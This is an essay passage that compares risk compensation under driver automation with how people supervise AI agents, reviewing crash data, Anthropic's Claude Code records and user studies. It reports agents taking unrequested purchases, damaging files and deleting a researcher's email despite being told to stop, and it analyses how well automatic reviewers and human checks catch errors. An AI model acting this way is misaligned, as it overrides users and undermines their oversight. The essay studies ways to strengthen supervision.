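The Nissan's highway results suggest a reduction in crashes of about a quarter, but the reduction was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and its steering works only behind another car. Something about these cars or their owners other than the automation probably explains much of the difference. Better headlights are one possible explanation, since the reduction in highway lane departures was greatest in the dark.

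Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. When IIHS (2024) announced the results, its president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats." The institute's position has not changed. Its senior vice president, Jessica Jermakian, said in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* (June 2026) that the data showed no benefit from ACC and lane centering.

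The crash data do not rule out a sizable effect while the system is on, because the records show only which cars had it. In an earlier study that Cicchino cites, drivers used Volvo's system for an average of 8 to 20 percent of their highway miles, depending on the version. If a system is on for 20 percent of the miles and halves the crash rate during that time, the overall rate falls by only 10 percent, well within the confidence interval for the BMWs. If it instead raises the crash rate by half while on, the overall rate rises by 10 percent, also within the interval.

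Crash records are also a poor measure of distraction. According to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026), data from safe-driving apps showed phone use in the 30 seconds before 7 percent of single-vehicle crashes and 8 percent of two-vehicle crashes. Police recorded phone use in less than 1 percent of the same crashes. To learn whether automation leads to phone-related crashes, researchers will therefore need data from phones or cameras as well as police reports.

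### How much must a system prevent to break even?

Where crash data are lacking, a simple calculation can show how much safety a behavioral change might cost. By the older rule of thumb cited earlier, of 3 percent more crashes per 1 km/h, the average increase of 2.5 km/h in the early ACC experiments where speed rose would add 7.5 percent. If the system prevents a share p of crashes, it breaks even when

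1.075 × (1 − p) = 1, so p = 1 − 1 / 1.075 ≈ 0.07

The system must therefore prevent about 7 percent of crashes to offset the extra speed. This estimate is pessimistic because it uses only the experiments in which speed increased. With the average change across all nine experiments, 0.1 km/h, the system would need to prevent 0.3 percent.

The 7 percent refers to all crashes while the system is in use, but ACC and lane keeping can prevent only some kinds. In Cicchino's figures for 2021, about 10 percent of American crashes happened on interstate highways, and 6 percent were interstate rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures. These types, which partial automation might prevent, were thus about 60 percent of interstate crashes. As a rough estimate, partial automation would have to prevent 7 / 0.6, or about 12 percent, of them to reduce the total by 7 percent, in addition to those that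 automatic emergency braking already prevents.

This calculation leaves out attention, which may matter more than speed. IIHS reports that looking away from the road for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. Suppose drivers spend 5 percent of their time in this riskier state without the system and 10 percent with it. Their average risk rises from 1.05 to 1.10 times the attentive level, an increase of 4.8 percent. Combined with the added risk from higher speed, this gives 1.075 × 1.048 = 1.127, so the system must prevent about 11 percent of crashes to offset the added risk. The 5 and 10 percent figures are invented, so anyone using this calculation should replace them with measured values.

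The sum also leaves out crash severity. A car at 102.5 km/h has 5 percent more kinetic energy than one at 100 km/h, so the remaining crashes may do more harm even if their number stays the same. The sum also excludes extra trips people make because driving has become easier, and changes in their manual driving after they switch the system off. Less fatigue on long journeys would count in the system's favor.

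Once crash rates are available, they are a better guide than this calculation because they already include the effects of any speeding or distraction. A true rate ratio below 1 would mean that the system had reduced crashes overall. Cicchino estimated a ratio of 0.90 (confidence interval 0.69 to 1.18) for rear-end highway crashes in Nissans with ACC, compared with emergency braking alone. That range includes both a substantial net benefit and a net increase in crashes.

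## Applying the findings to people who supervise AI agents

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as writing software or booking a trip, while the person who set the task supervises. Developers give agents safeguards against mistakes, including approval prompts before the agent acts, an undo function, and an automatic reviewer, which is a second model that blocks dangerous actions. The research on drivers looks like a precedent for the worry that people will check an agent less once it has any of these safeguards.

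Most of that research is a weaker precedent than it looks because it compares driving with automation to driving by hand, which is like comparing using an agent to doing the job oneself. Giving an agent a safeguard is more like adding a collision warning to a car that already steers and brakes itself, and the studies of collision warnings described earlier had conflicting results. For approval prompts, the best precedent is probably the Tesla drivers who learned to satisfy the steering sensor and then went back to what they were doing. An undo function limits the harm after a mistake, as an airbag does, but nothing in a car can reverse a crash.

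### Matching the outcomes

| Driving | Supervising an agent | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Size of the tasks people delegate, and how many they start | A better agent can handle bigger tasks |
| Secondary tasks | Attention given to other things while the agent works | Freeing the user's time is often the purpose of the agent |
| Headway | Work the agent can do before anyone checks it, and how much of it is reversible | The safeguard may set this margin itself |
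| Takeover | Whether the user steps in after an error, and when | A better agent leaves fewer errors to catch |

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) provides the clearest sign of people "speeding up", using records of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of work without a stop, about one in a thousand, nearly doubled in length from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic argues that better models cannot be the only cause of the increase, because the length rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. The tasks, the product and the users were also changing.

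People can also delegate faster by running many agents at once. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code changes in open-source AI projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the changes made without AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes made with AI, and it fell below 30 percent for people running fleets of agents. The 8-point gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. These figures count reviews by a second person, so they are weak evidence of how carefully the agent's user checked the work.

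*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 employees of a technology company as they supervised an agent that operates a web browser. Eight of them wanted to leave it running and do something else. That isn't necessarily behavioral adaptation, any more than reading is in a car with conditional automation, but it matters whether people check the work properly when they come back. On a task that asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, person and agent together gave the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts.

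In an invented example of the counterpart of headway, an agent acts every 10 seconds and its user checks on it every 30 minutes, so up to 180 actions go unchecked. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions other companies' software takes through its models are irreversible. At that rate, one or two of the 180 would be irreversible. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally and An, 2026), 20 students gave an agent wide freedom in low-stakes tasks but wanted to confirm irreversible actions that other people would see. This is sensible, like watching the road more closely in heavy traffic. The study does not show whether an undo function makes people careless, because it compared different tasks instead of the same task with and without undo.

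A user may step in after noticing an error, as in a silent failure, or after the agent asks a question, which is more like a takeover request. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than its users interrupted it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising agents in a study of 48 people and concluded that more involvement does not by itself make supervision effective. People also have to recognize the critical moment early enough to act.

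Counting interventions is as misleading a measure of a user's carefulness as headway is of a driver's while ACC is on. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors and its user catches half of them. If an automatic reviewer stops 8 of the 10 first, an equally careful user will catch 1 of the remaining 2, so interventions fall from 5 to 1.

### How supervision changes with experience

In Anthropic's records, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

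That may be right, but interruptions are only a rough measure of how closely users watch the agent. In 32 percent of them, users were supplying corrections or missing technical context, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code asked for approval by default at that time, so new users' approval habits could hardly change except toward fewer approvals.

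The users who reached 750 sessions were also unusually active. The records cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so these users averaged about five sessions a day. They may have been more willing than most to skip approvals from the start.

Interventions can also become less frequent because models improve. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, a drop of 39 percent, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic does not give the success rates, but if they rose from 30 to 60 percent, failures would have fallen by 43 percent. That could explain the whole drop in interventions even if nobody became less vigilant.

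Records of approvals and interruptions also leave out much of what supervisors do. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed it afterward. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. Some users may have moved their checking to the plan, where it takes less effort. They may then assume the agent will do what the plan says, a risky shortcut that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes as common.

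### Where the match fails

A driver has seconds to respond, while the user of an agent often has minutes or hours. Reaction time is therefore of little use as a measure in most experiments on agents, though some errors are urgent. For example, Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes an agent that began deleting a safety researcher's email and did not stop when she told it to.

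People with more time may still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, and people fixed 28 of these 71 defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

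The danger also differs, since a driver who stops watching may die, while an agent's user usually risks losing data or money. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval. Many people knowingly accept this risk to avoid hundreds of prompts. The reports cannot show how risky the choice is, because nobody files one when automatic approval causes no trouble. Still, theories about how drivers respond to fear of a crash may not apply to people who fear losing some work.

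Drivers are practiced at braking for a stopped car, but many people give AI agents work that they could not check themselves. In Dissanayake's experiment, Python beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. The percentages are rough, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they suggest a difficulty in studying adaptation. A user who cannot read the code may accept it whether or not there is a safeguard. Experimenters should first test how well each person finds such errors without an agent.

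The last difference, and perhaps the most important, is that drivers who hit a stationary queue find out immediately, but an agent's errors can stay hidden for months. In 34 of the 43 tasks where people left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Kovordányi's account of learning from outcomes implies that each hidden error would count as a success, so people could learn to check less even when an agent often fails.

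Vigilance may fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and some defects were much harder than others. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

People did something beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, such as rerunning an example, but only 35 tasks included a targeted check that produced evidence that could reveal the defect. This resembles a driver facing the road without taking it in, so a count of checks can overstate supervision. Asking people whether they check can also be misleading. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 75.9 percent of users said they check an agent's work, but one explained that this meant looking for simple syntax errors.

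### Has anyone isolated the effect of a safeguard?

None of these studies separates the effect of a safeguard on an agent's user from the effects of experience and better models. Yan's experiment comes closest, because all 113 participants supervised the same simulated agent for the same short session. They had no professional software background. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

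One group had to approve or deny all 18 actions. For a second group, an automatic reviewer allowed 8 harmless actions and left people to decide on the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones. The second group approved 46 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 percent in the first. This is consistent with a reviewer making people less careful, but the difference is small. Even if every decision were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +14 percentage points. Unrequested actions also made up 7 of 10 prompts with the reviewer, compared with 7 of 18 without it. Someone who expects to approve most prompts could therefore approve more unrequested actions when there is a reviewer, even if they don't trust the agent any more.

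A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me," then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The share of unrequested actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in this group than in the group that reviewed each action individually (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32). Yan cautions that the designs differed in several ways, so something other than writing the rules could have caused the difference. The result is also not evidence of risk compensation, since all three groups felt about equally in control. Participants in all three groups had nothing real at stake.

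Anthropic's test of its automatic reviewer was much larger. The company paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt per person with a dangerous command. Testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, and the reviewer caught 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Each person saw only one dangerous command, which kept it a surprise. However, Anthropic used the results to promote the reviewer and did not test whether people check less when the reviewer is on.

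If users stopped reading prompts altogether, it would hardly matter for commands like these. The reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so the combined catch would fall from 943 to 937, or from 89.6 to 89.0 percent. The greater danger is that people also relax about errors the reviewer does not look for, such as code that runs safely but gives the wrong answer. Miller's drivers made a similar mistake when they followed the car ahead more closely while using a system that could only steer.

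The clearest comparison of people working with and without an automatic check used a robot instead of an AI agent. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), researchers in Berlin asked 42 students to find defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. In the last of four rounds, the robot missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of these on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone, even though both groups searched almost all of each board.

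This looks like adaptation, but practice could explain some of it. Before the last round, the students working alone had searched for 72 defects without help, while the robot had marked the same 72 for the other group. The researchers also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, so different kinds of people may have signed up for each.

Supervision can also work well. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they sometimes avoided the traps without noticing them, so avoiding a trap does not show that they were alert. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a tool that flags risks in chatbot answers made users more aware of the risks but did not consistently lead them to check more. The researchers warn that people may rely too much on the tool.

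### What to borrow from the driving experiments

The first method to borrow from the driving studies is a control group that measures the effect of practice. Without one, Miller would have roughly doubled the estimated effect of lane keeping. Dissanayake's participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their earlier results. If the researchers had added a safeguard between the rounds, that improvement could have hidden a large drop in care. One group should therefore work without the safeguard throughout, and both groups should use the same version of the agent.

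People also need to be free to choose how they supervise. As in the Leeds simulator, they should have something else to do, perhaps a second paid task, and be able to read, test or ignore the agent's work. The experimenter can then record whether their checks could have exposed the error. Self-ratings may help if the experimenter asks the right question. In Dissanayake's study, people's confidence barely differed between the defects they fixed and those they missed, but they rated their checking as more thorough on the tasks where they found the defect.

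Finally, the experiment needs a withdrawal phase. After several sessions, the experimenter would switch off the automatic reviewer, tell everyone, and test whether people who had used it catch fewer errors than the control group. Any error planted while the reviewer is on should be one it cannot detect, so that any difference comes from the user. Each person should face only one planted error, so that neither group gets more practice at catching them. Half of each group would face it before the withdrawal and half after. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50 to 30 percent, with 80 percent power at each stage, would take about 93 people in each of the four combinations of group and stage, or 372 in all.
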